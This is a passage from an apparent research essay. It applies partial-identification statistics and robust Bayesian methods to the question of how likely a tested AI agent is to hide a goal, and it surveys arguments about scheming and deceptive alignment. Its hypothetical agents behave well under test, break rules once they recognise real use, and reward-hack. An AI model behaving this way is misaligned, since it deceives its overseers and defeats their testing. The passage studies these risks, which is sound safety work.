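Part of the prior is "unrevisable" only by the kind of data available. Jiang points out that a posterior from one study can serve as the prior for another, which may have data that distinguish the hypotheses. Suppose that researchers could read a model's internal states with a method that detected 80% of concealed goals and raised a false alarm for 10% of systems with the intended goal. If it raised no alarm for the office agent, the odds of a concealed goal to the intended goal would fall from 1:6 to 1:27.

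An assessor can also leave out the part of the prior that the data never change. Kline and Tamer (2016), in *Bayesian inference in a class of partially identified models*, put a prior only on the reduced-form parameter, update it, and work out the identified set for each value of the parameter. The first assessor could then report a 99.75% probability that unlimited tests would leave the concealed goal possible, and a zero probability that they would leave only the intended goal possible. With enough data, these probabilities generally approach 1 for true statements about the identified set and 0 for false ones, whatever the prior. The developer can use this method to learn how much the tests could establish, but still needs a prior over the goals to learn how likely the concealed goal is.

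### Credible intervals and confidence intervals

The part of the prior that the data never change affects intervals as well as probabilities. A Bayesian's 90% credible interval contains 90% of the posterior probability. A frequentist's 90% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true value in at least 90% of repeated samples, whatever that value is. When the data identify a quantity, the two intervals usually agree in large samples. Moon and Schorfheide prove that they differ when the quantity is only set-identified.

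In their simplest example, as in the bound on the office agent, the unknown lies in an interval of known length, and the data show where the interval starts. Suppose another agent breaks a rule in 1,000 of 10,000 tests, and tests again resemble 90% of use. Its violation rate in use is then between 9% and 19%.

| Interval for the violation rate in use | Range |
|---|---|
| 90% credible interval, with a flat prior inside the identified set | 9.5% to 18.5% |
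| Estimated identified set | 9% to 19% |
| 90% confidence interval | 8.7% to 19.3% |

The credible interval can lie strictly inside the identified set because it only has to contain 90% of the assessor's belief, leaving out 5% at each end. The confidence interval has to extend beyond the set by a margin because, if the true rate were exactly 19%, sampling error would put the estimated upper limit too low about half the time. More tests would shrink that margin towards zero, but the credible interval would stay about half a percentage point inside each end of the set.

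This is awkward after a clean record. If an assessor spreads belief evenly over violation rates from 0% to 10%, the 90% credible interval after unlimited clean tests is 0.5% to 9.5%. It excludes both 0%, the rate under the intended goal, and 10%, the rate under the concealed goal. No test result counts against either rate, so it would be a mistake to read the interval as a finding about the system. In the published version of the paper, Moon and Schorfheide (2012) recommend reporting the estimated identified set and information about the unrevisable prior alongside any credible interval.

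### Why a flat prior is not neutral

An even spread of belief over one quantity is uneven over another, so an assessor who doesn't know how to spread belief inside the identified set can't avoid adding to the data by spreading it evenly.

Let *r* be the violation rate in the 10% of situations that the office agent can recognise as real. After unlimited clean tests, the overall rate in use is 0.1 × *r*. With a flat prior on *r*, there is a 10% chance that *r* is below 10%, and so a 10% chance that the overall rate is below 1%.

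Another assessor thinks a violation occurs only if the agent has something to gain and decides to act. This assessor gives each condition the same unknown probability *s*, so that *r* = *s*², and puts a flat prior on *s*. Then *r* is below 10% whenever *s* is below about 0.32, so the chance that the overall rate is below 1% is 32%. The expected rate is 3.3%, instead of the 5% that the first assessor got from a flat prior on *r*.

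When the data identify a quantity, this choice soon stops mattering. The table compares the violation rate in tests, which the data identify, with *r*, which they do not. It assumes beliefs about the two rates are independent.

| Probability that... | Flat prior on the rate | Flat prior on its square root |
|---|---|---|
| the rate in tests is below 1%, before testing | 1% | 10% |
| the same, after 100 clean tests | 64% | 85% |
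| the same, after 1,000 clean tests | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| *r* is below 10%, before testing | 10% | 32% |
| the same, after any number of clean tests | 10% | 32% |

### The dispute over vector autoregressions

Macroeconomists have argued about a flat prior of this kind for more than a decade. They use vector autoregressions, which predict several economic series, such as output, inflation and interest rates, from the recent values of all of them. They attribute the prediction errors to shocks, such as a surprise decision by the central bank. The data show how large the errors are and how they move together, but many sets of shocks would produce the same pattern. Researchers narrow the choice with sign restrictions, for example by keeping only shocks that raise interest rates and lower inflation, but several answers usually remain.

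The conventional method describes each possible set of shocks by a rotation (an orthogonal matrix) and treats every rotation as equally likely. The pattern of prediction errors corresponds to the office agent's violation rate in tests, and the rotation corresponds to the agent's goal. As with *r* and *s*, a flat prior over rotations is not flat over the effects that economists care about. With two series, the immediate effect of a shock on one of them is proportional to the cosine of an angle. If every angle is equally likely, the effect, positive or negative, has a 29% chance of exceeding nine-tenths of its maximum size, compared with 10% if every effect were equally likely.

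In *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information*, Baumeister and Hamilton (2015) derive the priors that the conventional method implies for the effects of shocks, and observe that the influence of these priors never vanishes, however long the data series. They propose that researchers acknowledge and defend their prior beliefs, and illustrate this with a model of the US labour market.

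Baumeister and Hamilton's best-known example, from 2018, used US data on inflation, the federal funds rate (the central bank's main interest rate) and the output gap (the difference between actual output and what the economy could sustain). They applied the conventional method without any explicit sign restrictions and scaled the policy shock to raise the funds rate by a quarter of a percentage point. Under the posterior, output was more likely to rise than to fall after this tightening. They found this worrying because they had put in no economic assumptions, and they blamed the flat prior over rotations.

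Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner (2026) reply in *Inference Based on Scale, Label, and Economic Restrictions* that this criticism called nearly a hundred prominent studies into question and misidentifies the cause. Scaling the shock to raise the funds rate fixes its direction, so it imposes a sign restriction after all. When they measured the effects of a shock of typical size and left its direction open, the estimated effect on output was centred on zero. They trace the rise in output to the data, in which unexpected movements in the funds rate and the output gap have a covariance of 0.05. When they set that covariance to zero and kept the sign restriction, the immediate effect on output was again symmetric around zero.

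The reply shows that the flat prior does not by itself favour a rise in output. It gives no evidence that a tightening raises output, because every rotation fits the covariance of 0.05 equally well, including those in which a tightening lowers output. A researcher who gave those rotations more weight would get a different answer from the same data. The estimate centred on zero is no more informative, since a shock of unknown direction mixes tightenings with loosenings and would give a symmetric result whatever the data. Arias and colleagues note that the data do not update the prior over rotations.

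Their earlier paper, *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* (2025), defends the conventional method more generally. It proves that for researchers who want to draw conclusions about all the effects jointly, a flat prior over rotations is necessary and sufficient for a flat joint prior. A 2023 draft of the paper accepts that the prior for any single effect may not be flat, but argues that it typically does not drive the posterior once researchers allow for uncertainty about the reduced-form parameters. The theorem is useful to researchers who already want a flat joint prior, but it does not show why they should want one.

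Inoue and Kilian (2025), in *The Conventional Impulse Response Prior in VAR Models with Sign Restrictions*, question the appeal of flat priors. They argue that a researcher need not find several values equally plausible just because the data cannot distinguish between them. For example, a researcher who believes that monetary policy has little immediate effect on output can hold that belief whether or not a model can identify the effect.

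They also object that the debate has focused on the prior for given values of the reduced-form parameters, although researchers are uncertain about those values too. They recommend simulating the whole prior and publishing it. This is good practice, but a large sample nearly determines the reduced-form parameters and leaves only the conditional prior that the critics examined.

Inoue and Kilian (2026), in *When Is the Use of Gaussian-Inverse Wishart-Haar Priors Appropriate?*, emphasise that how much the choice of prior matters depends on the width of the identified set. They think economists have overstated the influence of the flat prior over rotations, because in some models the restrictions and the data together leave it little effect on the estimate. To check this, they compare the conventional estimate with the ends of the identified set, which they compute using Giacomini and Kitagawa's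 method for covering every prior over rotations. By this standard, they find the set quite tight in Kilian and Zhou's 2022 model of gasoline prices and inflation, but not in Uhlig's 2005 study of monetary policy.

The identified set for the office agent's violation rate runs from 0% to 10%, so every prior supports the claim that the rate is below 15%. The claim that the rate is below 1% depends on the prior, as does any probability assigned to the concealed goal.

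### The case for a single prior

A defender of single-prior analysis can accept that the data never revise part of the prior and still prefer a single prior to bounds. One advantage is coherence, because the assessor's statements about the goal, the rate and the harm all follow from the same probabilities and so cannot contradict each other. An assessor who gave the concealed goal a probability of 14.2% could not coherently expect a violation rate of 0.1% in use, because the concealed goal alone contributes 1.4%. Florens and Simoni recall a 1971 remark by the statistician Dennis Lindley that unidentified quantities cause no real difficulty in Bayesian analysis. If the prior probabilities add up to 1, there is always a posterior.

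That posterior gives a developer a definite figure to use in a decision. If every violation costs $10,000, the first assessor expects damage of about $144 per situation and the second about $16. Without a prior, the bounds on expected damage are $0 and $1,000. As Moon and Schorfheide observe, a Bayesian can choose the action with the lowest expected loss without computing an interval.

A prior can also use knowledge that doesn't rule anything out. In the earlier example, researchers found concealed goals in two of a thousand similar systems, so an assessor could start with a probability of 0.2% for the concealed goal. With 30% on the visible proxy, the 100 clean tests would raise that 0.2% to about 0.3%. If the researchers had found concealed goals in half the systems, the probability after the tests would be about 71%.

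Someone who narrows a bound with a firm assumption also relies on prior belief, and treats it as certain. In *Advances in Using Vector Autoregressions to Estimate Structural Magnitudes*, Baumeister and Hamilton (2020) describe the traditional approach to identification as a claim to exact prior information, and recommend Bayesian methods to admit that the information may be wrong. For example, if we assume that the office agent breaks a rule in at most a fifth of recognisably real situations, we rule out a rate of 21% entirely while still allowing 20%. A prior can instead assign gradually less probability to higher rates.

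All this depends on having a prior that the assessor can defend. Inoue and Kilian defend one in the gasoline model. The conventional method implies a prior in which a 10% rise in the price of gasoline most likely adds about 0.2 percentage points to consumer price inflation at first. Nobody deliberately chose this substantial belief, but Inoue and Kilian judge it reasonable because motor fuel accounted for 2.89% of US consumer spending over the period, so the direct effect should be slightly less than 0.289 points. Defending the 1-to-6 odds on the concealed goal would require a comparable outside figure.

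A researcher without such a figure could choose a prior opposed to their own view, since evidence that overcomes an unfavourable prior is more persuasive. This option, which Inoue and Kilian mention, works for the part of a prior that the data can revise. An assessor who began with 90% on the visible proxy would have about 5% on it after 100 clean tests and 0.03% after 200. But a concealed share that began at one half would stay at one half after any number of clean tests, even if the system had the intended goal.

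## Where a prior over AI goals could come from

An assessor who wants to defend a particular concealed share, such as 1 in 7, needs support from outside the test record. The nearest equivalent to a concealed goal that AI researchers have debated is "scheming", also called "deceptive alignment". A schemer is a system that performs well in training because good performance will help it, or other AI systems, gain power later. Arguments about how often training produces schemers are based on the number of possible goals, simplicity, how training works, past cases and expert judgement. Such an argument might support a number for the concealed share, a range, or only an ordering, such as that one system is more likely than another to have a concealed goal.

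### Counting the possible goals

In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) starts from the identification problem, which is that a deceptive model and an aligned one behave identically throughout training. He compares the kinds of model that could result to people who follow the Bible. Christ follows it because he has God's own values, Luther because he is devoted to the text, and Pascal because obedience is a good bet whatever else he wants. There is only one way to be Christ and a few ways to be Luther, but a Pascal could have any desire.

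*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) sets out a counting argument about which goals training is likely to produce. Suppose training rewards a model for collecting gold coins. A model with the intended goal has to value gold coins. A schemer performs well in training to gain power later. It could value paperclips, staples or happiness, since power would help with any of them. Many more goals lead to scheming than to honest good performance, so training will probably produce a schemer, other things being equal.

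The last step assumes that training is about equally likely to produce each individual model. Carlsmith doubts this. In his analogy, a town having ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one doesn't show that Bob ate Chinese food, because he may prefer Mexican. Training can also overcome a large difference in numbers. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, and each step of training could rule out half the remaining models, 100 extra steps would be enough to select a non-schemer, and a large training run may have more than a million.

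Belrose and Pope (2024) reject the assumption altogether in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They point out that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never learn anything general. In one experiment, researchers trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with four-digit numbers. Almost every function that fits those 992 problems gives wrong answers to the rest, yet the network learned to solve new ones. Researchers who searched for networks that fail in this way found some that fitted their training data almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training on the same task reached 98.5% accuracy.

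Defenders of counting reply that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. Training sets a network's parameters, and many more parameter settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so counting settings would correctly predict that networks generalise. But nobody knows how to count the settings that produce a concealed goal. Hubinger himself says that researchers understand the biases of training poorly.

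Researchers know that the addition network generalised because they checked its answers to new problems. But an office agent with the concealed goal would pass new tests too. The success of neural networks on new data is therefore good evidence about test-like situations, where the intended and concealed goals lead to the same behaviour, and much weaker evidence about the other 10% of use.

An assessor who accepts equal probabilities still has to decide what counts as one goal. Suppose an office agent might want any of 99 things badly enough to conceal it, and might break any of four kinds of rule once it knows it is not being tested.

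| How the assessor divides the possibilities | Intended | Concealed | Concealed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| By type of goal | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| By the kind of rule the system breaks in use, if any | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| By what the system ultimately wants | 1 | 99 | 99% |

The same agent gets a concealed share of 50%, 80% or 99%, depending on the assessor's categories. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares this problem to Bertrand's paradox, in which the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle is undefined until we specify how the chord is chosen. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random on the circle, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random from the whole area inside the circle.

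A commenter on the post objects that friendly goals take up a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any reasonable division. The author replies with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, but natural selection made legs common. We don't know how hard it is to build a training process that selects friendly goals as reliably.

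Carlsmith relies on what he calls a hazy counting argument: there are many ways to become a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a good reason to expect otherwise. Belrose and Pope answer that people could once have said the same about networks that fail to generalise. Their reply shows that a large count is compatible with a tiny frequency, but not that concealed goals are rare. Counting gives an assessor a reason to include a concealed goal among the hypotheses, but no way to choose between a probability of 0.1% and one of 99%.

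### Preferring simple goals

A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. In a common version, each extra bit of description halves the probability. If the concealed goal takes three bits more to describe than the intended one, it gets 1/9 of their combined probability, or about 11%. If it takes three bits fewer, it gets about 89%. Ten bits more would give it about 0.1%, and ten bits fewer about 99.9%.

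The length of a description depends on the language. Carlsmith notes that theorists often ignore this because switching between programming languages changes lengths by at most a constant. The constant matters here because changing the difference between the two goals' description lengths by three bits would multiply or divide the odds by eight. Carlsmith prefers to measure how many of a network's parameters a goal uses, but does not claim to know how to do this exactly.

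Even the direction of the difference is disputed. A schemer could have a very simple goal, because almost any goal can motivate scheming, while the intended goal may be complicated. But both systems need detailed concepts of honesty and of what people want, if only to pass the tests, so a schemer can be simpler only in how it uses those concepts. It also has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, and watch for chances to stop behaving well. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal.

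A deeper difficulty is that behaviour depends on an agent's beliefs and planning as well as its goals. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) gives a bargaining example in which one player proposes how to split a pot worth 1, and the other accepts or gets nothing. The second player accepts an unfair offer only if it is above 0.2. This threshold is the sum of the player's dislike of unfairness and the value of a reputation for toughness in later games. The dislike could account for 0.15 and the reputation for 0.05, or the other way round.

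Both accounts use the same formula with the same two numbers, so a preference for simplicity doesn't favor either one. They also fit every observed game equally well, so a proposer who starts out 90% sure of the second account stays 90% sure however many games they watch. But in a final game, where reputation is worthless, the first kind of player rejects offers below 0.15, while the second accepts anything above 0.05. The proposer's best offer is therefore just above 0.05, and they get nothing if the first account is true.

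Armstrong and Mindermann argued in 2018 that simplicity cannot, in general, separate an agent's preferences from its planning. For example, an agent that always chooses the best action according to some score behaves exactly like one that always chooses the worst action according to the negative of that score. The two agents have opposite preferences, but their descriptions are almost equally long.

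Economists have a similar dispute. Milton Friedman advised scientists to use criteria such as simplicity to choose among hypotheses that fit the data equally well, and admitted that the choice was partly arbitrary. Manski objects that Friedman never considered making predictions under all of these hypotheses. He also finds "simplicity" vague and knows of no serious basis for believing that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. Simple parts often combine into complicated wholes, as molecules do in a living cell.

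Manski also cites Sterkenburg (2025), who defends Occam's razor using statistical learning theory, without assuming that the truth is simple. In that theory, someone who chooses from a restricted class of rules needs less data before a rule's success on the data reliably indicates success on new cases, so preferring simplicity is sensible even in a complicated world. But the standard guarantees of this kind cover only new cases from the same source as the data. For the office agent, those are more situations like its tests, where the intended and concealed goals predict the same behaviour. A developer could therefore accept Sterkenburg's argument and still have no reason to favour the intended goal.

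Simplicity may be more useful for describing what training tends to produce than for judging what is true. Hubinger describes a network that learned to sort blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another, which it could have done by colour or by shape. When researchers swapped the colours, the network consistently sorted by colour, which suggests that colour is easier to learn through training. The researchers discovered this preference by experiment and could not have deduced it from a definition of simplicity.

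### What training selects for

The behavioural selection model, which Mallen and Shlegeris proposed in December 2025, treats training as a process in which motivations compete. A motivation is "fit" if the actions it produces in training cause the system to keep it. Mallen (2026), in *Fitness-Seekers*, a post for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes three kinds of motivation that could be as fit as possible:

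- A fitness-seeker wants to be selected, or wants something closely tied to selection, such as a high reward.
- A schemer wants something else in the long term, and seeks selection as a means to it.
- A kludge is a collection of narrower motives that together happen to score well.

All three produce approximately the same behaviour in training, so selection does not determine which one a developer gets. According to Mallen, the outcome depends on other properties of the motivations, which he calls "implicit priors". An assessor who wants to derive a prior from the training process therefore needs another prior to do so.

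Mallen offers a reason to rank schemers below fitness-seekers. A schemer must also reason that it should seek selection only while this serves its long-term goal. If that condition never makes a difference in training, the part of the network that computes it may weaken. This ranking is plausible, but the concealed share depends on a different comparison, between the concealed goal and the intended one. On that comparison, Mallen says only that some training techniques can help the intended motivation come close to the maximum fitness.

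An assessor can say more about how the risk of scheming varies between systems. Carlsmith expects less scheming from systems trained on shorter tasks, and from systems whose developers search hard for failures before the system understands that it is in training. He expects more scheming from more powerful systems, because they have a better chance of escaping control. A developer could use these comparisons to choose a safer training method without knowing what share of the systems trained by each method would conceal their goals.

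A prior over an AI system's goals also depends on how developers respond to bad signs. Mallen thinks they would probably notice a system that wants reward for its current task. They could give it control of its own reward inside an isolated computer, truthfully tell it that it has this control, and see whether it sets the reward to the maximum. A system that wants to keep its influence over future behaviour would give up the reward to avoid being withdrawn. If developers train away the motivations they notice, those that remain may be harder to notice.

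Suppose that out of 100 systems, 80 have the intended goal, 15 have a bad goal that tests reveal and 5 have a concealed bad goal. If the developer discards the 15, the concealed share among the rest is 5 in 85, or 5.9%. If the developer instead retrains them until they pass, and 10 acquire the intended goal while 5 acquire the concealed one, the share becomes 10 in 100. Every remaining system passes the final tests under either policy, so an assessor who sees only those results cannot tell which policy the developer followed. The history of training and failed tests is therefore relevant evidence.

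*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a later post by one of the model's authors, acknowledges a large omission in the model, which ignores how a system's own reflection affects its motivations. The post suggests that reflection might be their dominant cause. It also predicts that AI motivations will change after release, through something like human culture, once systems have better memory and communicate more with each other. A prior based on training alone could therefore be right on the day of release and wrong after a year of use.

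### Learning from past systems

An assessor who bases a prior on how often comparable systems have had concealed goals has to decide which systems are comparable. Statisticians call this the reference-class problem. In *A dialogue on deceptive alignment risks* (2024), an advocate points to job seekers and politicians, who often misrepresent their motives to get ahead. A sceptic replies that the analogy works only if the same causes operate in AI systems. Belrose and Pope prefer a comparison with parts of the brain. They observe that the regions that process language do not merely pretend to process it while pursuing a hidden objective. Concealment is common in the first reference class and absent from the second, and neither class includes any AI systems.

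Comparing AI systems only with other AI systems doesn't settle what to count. A prior for the office agent requires the share of *systems* with a concealed goal, but studies of language models mostly report shares of runs or transcripts. The cheating rates that peralice measured for Claude Fable 5.2, for example, all describe a single model. Ten thousand runs of one model still come from one system, and several models from the same company may share whatever in their training produced the goal, so they may not be independent cases.

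Incidents also reveal behaviour more clearly than motives. Developers often observe reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task. The post on behavioural selection points out that a model might do this because it wants reward or wants to appear successful, out of a mixture of habits, or as part of a longer scheme. Among a thousand incidents of reward hacking, many could therefore involve concealed goals, or none could.

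Some misdirected goals are easy to find once researchers know where to look. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right and ignored the coin when the researchers moved it. Putting the coin elsewhere in a couple of per cent of training episodes fixed the problem. This agent had no reason to hide its goal, and the researchers could expose it by changing the level. A count of discovered cases will include many like this one and few in which a system behaved well whenever it might be under test.

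Undetected cases can make an estimated frequency far too low. Suppose auditors examine 1,000 systems and find two concealed goals. If their method detects 80% of such goals, the true number is probably two or three. If it detects only 1%, the best estimate is 200. Ordinary behavioural tests detect no concealed goals, so a negative result from them is uninformative.

An audit with a known detection rate could support a range for the share of AI systems that have concealed goals. Suppose auditors use a method that detects 80% of concealed goals, examine 50 comparable systems and find none. The 95% upper limit on that share is then about 7%. If the method detects only 10%, the limit is about 58%. To measure the detection rate, auditors need systems whose goals they already know, such as the model that Hua and colleagues trained to behave differently under test. A method could work well on goals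 that researchers planted but badly on goals that arose by accident, in which case the 7% limit would be too low.

### Asking experts

Published estimates could supply a prior, but they differ widely. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25% in November 2023. Belrose and Pope suggested "perhaps 0.1% or less" in 2024. Wheaton puts it below 1% in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. He argues, in part, that a system gains from deception only if it cares more about what it can achieve after escaping oversight than about what it can achieve before. During the long first stage of training, a system that understood its situation would expect oversight to continue for a long time.

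The highest figure is at least 250 times the lowest. After many clean tests, the office agent's expected violation rate in use would be 2.5% if its concealed share were 25%, and 0.01% if the share were 0.1%.

Some of the gap may arise because the two estimates are of different things. Carlsmith's 25% applies to a system that coherently pursues goals, understands its own situation, performs somewhat better than humans and was trained by standard methods on long and varied real-world tasks. Belrose and Pope's figure is for scheming that emerges spontaneously in future AI systems, and they doubt that goals are anything more basic than patterns of behaviour. An assessor would have to decide which description fits the office agent before using either number.

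Converting a probability of scheming into a concealed share requires an assumption about how many systems have faults that tests reveal, because the concealed share leaves those systems out. If 25% of systems are schemers and the other 75% have the intended goal, the share is 25%. If 25% are schemers, 25% have the intended goal and 50% have faults that tests reveal, the share is 50%. Carlsmith's figure is compatible with both cases.

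These estimates are also opinions rather than measurements. Carlsmith worries that scheming may seem plausible to him partly because the people around him take it seriously. If experts influence each other in this way, ten similar estimates may contain little more information than one. Both his estimate and Belrose and Pope's predate the 2026 measurements of how well models recognise tests. Those measurements make it more likely that one condition for a concealed goal is met, but they don't show how often training produces such a goal.

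An assessor can use the estimates to show that informed people have defended values from 0.1% to 25%, but the true share could lie outside that range.

### What evidence could settle

Nobody in this debate expects ordinary tests to reveal a schemer, so the disagreement is entirely about the prior, which those tests cannot revise. But much of that disagreement is about facts that other research could establish. Belrose and Pope argue that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change, whereas a schemer must change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. Researchers could measure how strongly training resists such switches. Carlsmith wonders whether a system that behaves well to protect its goal would succeed, since training might keep changing the goal anyway. Researchers could give a model a known goal and test whether that goal survives further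 training.

Evidence about the goal multiplies a sceptic's odds and a pessimist's odds by the same factor. The pessimist's concealed share of 25% corresponds to odds of 1 to 3, and the sceptic's share of 0.1% to odds of 1 to 999. A method of reading internal states as accurate as the one imagined earlier would divide both odds by 4.5 if it raised no alarm. Five such methods with independent errors would divide them by about 1,800 if none raised an alarm. The pessimist's share would fall to about 0.02% and the sceptic's to less than one in a million. Their shares would still differ by a factor of more than 300, but both would expect fewer than one violation in 10,000 situations.

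That calculation depends mostly on the five methods being independent. If they all miss the same concealed goals, five clean results provide little more evidence than one, and the pessimist's share stays near 7%. Auditors could look for shared blind spots by testing the methods on models with planted goals. The pessimist and the sceptic would then have to agree on how closely a planted goal resembles one that training produced by accident, and testing more planted goals of the same kind could not settle that.

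## Computing the range over every prior the data cannot correct

An assessor who cannot defend any particular concealed share can still do a Bayesian calculation by repeating it for every possible share and reporting the lowest and highest answers. *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models* (Giacomini and Kitagawa, 2021) works out this procedure for set-identified problems in general. The idea came from Kitagawa, whose 2011 working paper, *Inference and decision for set identified parameters using posterior lower and upper probabilities*, separated prior knowledge that data can revise from prior knowledge that they cannot. The 2021 paper merges and extends Kitagawa's 2012 paper on the subject and a 2015 paper by both economists on vector autoregressions.

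### One prior for the tests, every prior for the goal

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a single prior for the reduced-form parameter φ, the long-run violation rate in tests. For the office agent, suppose this is 70% on φ = 0 and 30% on φ = 5%.
2. For each value of φ, allow every way of dividing belief among the members of the identified set. If φ = 5%, the only member is the visible proxy, so there is nothing to divide. If φ = 0, the concealed share can be anything from 0 to 1.
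3. Update every prior in this set by Bayes' rule. The data change only the belief about φ, so one calculation serves for all of them.
4. Report the lowest and highest posterior probability of each claim.

*Robust Bayesian Analysis for Econometrics* (Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read, 2021) calls this choice of priors full ambiguity. After 100 clean tests, the probability that φ = 0 is 99.75%, and the probability of the concealed goal is 99.75% times the concealed share. That share can be anything from 0% to 100%, so the posterior range is 0% to 99.75%. It includes the 14.2% and 1.4% that the two single-prior assessors reached from the same record.

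Nobody has to try out the priors one at a time, because two formulas give the ends of the range. Write IS(φ) for the identified set at φ, and let D be any claim about the system:

lowest probability of D = posterior probability that all of IS(φ) lies inside D

highest probability of D = posterior probability that some of IS(φ) lies inside D

To make D as improbable as possible, you would move all the belief at each value of φ to a member of the identified set for which D is false. You can't do this where D is true of every member, so only those values of φ contribute to the lowest probability. To make D as probable as possible, you would move the belief to a member for which D is true, wherever there is one. In a 2020 draft of their paper, Giacomini and Kitagawa also prove that each probability between the two ends comes from some prior in the set.

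| Claim about the office agent after 100 clean tests | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
|---|---|---|
| The goal is the visible proxy | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| The goal is concealed | 0% | 99.75% |
| The goal is not concealed | 0.25% | 100% |
| The violation rate in use is below 1% | 0% | 99.75% |
| The violation rate in use is below 15% | 100% | 100% |

If the two probabilities are equal, the claim does not depend on the part of the prior that the data never change. In the third row, the probability that the goal is not concealed is at least 0.25%, but this is not reassuring, because it is just the probability that the system has the visible proxy goal.

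### The range of expected violation rates

For a quantity such as the violation rate in use, the assessor can report the range of posterior means, which are the averages that the different priors give after updating. Let ℓ(φ) and u(φ) be the lowest and highest values in the identified set at φ. The range is then

[average of ℓ(φ), average of u(φ)],

where both averages use the posterior for φ. If φ = 0, the office agent's violation rate in use is between 0% and 10%. If φ = 5%, it is 5%. After 100 clean tests, the lower end is 0.25% of 5%, or about 0.013%. The upper end is 99.75% of 10% plus the same 0.013%, or about 9.99%.

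In larger problems, a computer draws many values of φ from its posterior, finds the lower and upper ends of the identified set for each draw, and averages each end across the draws. The lowest probability of a claim is the fraction of draws in which the whole identified set satisfies it.

| Clean tests | Probability that φ = 0 | Range for the concealed goal | Range for the expected violation rate in use |
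|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 0% to 70% | 1.5% to 8.5% |
| 20 | 86.7% | 0% to 86.7% | 0.67% to 9.33% |
| 100 | 99.75% | 0% to 99.75% | 0.013% to 9.99% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 0% to 100% | 0% to 10% |

Both ranges widen as clean tests accumulate. Before testing, the assessor gave the visible proxy a probability of 30%, and that goal implies a definite violation rate. Clean tests shift that probability to the two goals that the assessor has no basis for comparing. The widening is correct, because each clean test is further evidence that the system has a goal that tests cannot reveal.

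The last row matches the prior-free bounds of 0% to 10%. When there are few tests, the Bayesian calculation also accounts for sampling error. A system with the visible proxy goal would pass 20 tests by luck about 36% of the time, and the calculation turns this into a probability of 13.3% that the agent has that goal. A prior-free analysis has to handle sampling error separately, usually with a confidence interval. Kline and Tamer point out that confidence intervals for set-identified quantities generally rely on approximations about repeated samples, whereas a Bayesian calculation uses only the researcher's sample.

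### Two theorems about large samples

Giacomini and Kitagawa's first theorem is that the range of posterior means converges to the true identified set as data accumulate, provided the set is convex. A set of numbers is convex if it has no gaps. The theorem also requires that the data eventually reveal φ, and that the set be bounded and change continuously with φ near φ's true value.

The range of means covers any gaps in the identified set. With only three goal hypotheses, the identified set for the office agent's violation rate after unlimited clean tests is {0%, 10%}, but the range of means includes every value from 0% to 10%. A mean of 4% comes from a prior with a concealed share of 40% and does not imply that any goal produces that rate. If the assessor allows a concealed goal to cause violations in any fraction of recognisably real situations, the identified set has no gap and the range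 converges to it.

The second theorem concerns the robust credible region, the shortest interval that has at least, say, 90% posterior probability under every prior in the set. Such an interval must contain the whole identified set with 90% posterior probability. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that, when the sample is large, it also contains the true identified set in 90% of repeated samples, so it is a valid confidence interval for that set.

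The theorem removes the conflict that Moon and Schorfheide found between credible and confidence intervals. For the agent that broke a rule in 1,000 of 10,000 tests, the 90% robust credible region is about 8.6% to 19.4%. It is slightly wider than the confidence interval of 8.7% to 19.3% because it has to contain the whole identified set, while the confidence interval only has to contain the true rate.

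The coverage theorem guarantees coverage for each fixed value of φ as the sample grows, but it doesn't give one sample size that is large enough for every φ. It also requires the ends of the identified set to change smoothly with φ. Intersection bounds can violate this condition, because an end has a kink wherever two of the combined limits are equal. If tests in accounts, purchasing and payroll are all clean, as a developer hopes, all three lower limits are zero and the condition can fail.

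The theorem also does not apply when the violation rate is exactly zero. Its usual proof assumes that estimates of φ scatter symmetrically around the truth, which they can't do when φ is already at its minimum. In this simple case, an assessor can calculate the region directly. With a flat prior on the rate in test-like situations, the 95% robust region after 100 clean tests is 0% to 12.6%. The earlier confidence-limit calculation gave an upper limit of 12.7%, so the two methods nearly agree here.

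### Measuring what a single prior contributed

A reader who sees only a single-prior result cannot tell how much of its precision comes from the data. Giacomini and Kitagawa propose this measure:

contribution of the prior = 1 − (width of the single-prior credible region ÷ width of the robust credible region)

A measure of 0 means that choosing a single prior did not narrow the interval, and a measure of 0.5 means that it halved the width. For the agent with 1,000 violations, the flat prior's credible interval is 9.0 percentage points wide and the robust region is about 10.9, so choosing the flat prior cut the width by about 17%.

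The measure works less well for a claim about a goal. Under the first assessor's prior for the office agent, the concealed goal has a posterior probability of 14.2%, so a 90% credible interval for the violation rate must run from 0% to 10%. The robust region is just as wide, so the measure is 0. Under the second assessor's prior, the intended goal has a probability of 98.3%, so the shortest 90% credible region is the single value 0%, and the measure is 1. The measures differ even though both assessors relied equally on their priors to divide belief between the intended and concealed goals. Printing each assessor's probability next to the range of 0% to 99.75% is more informative for this purpose.

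### An application to monetary policy

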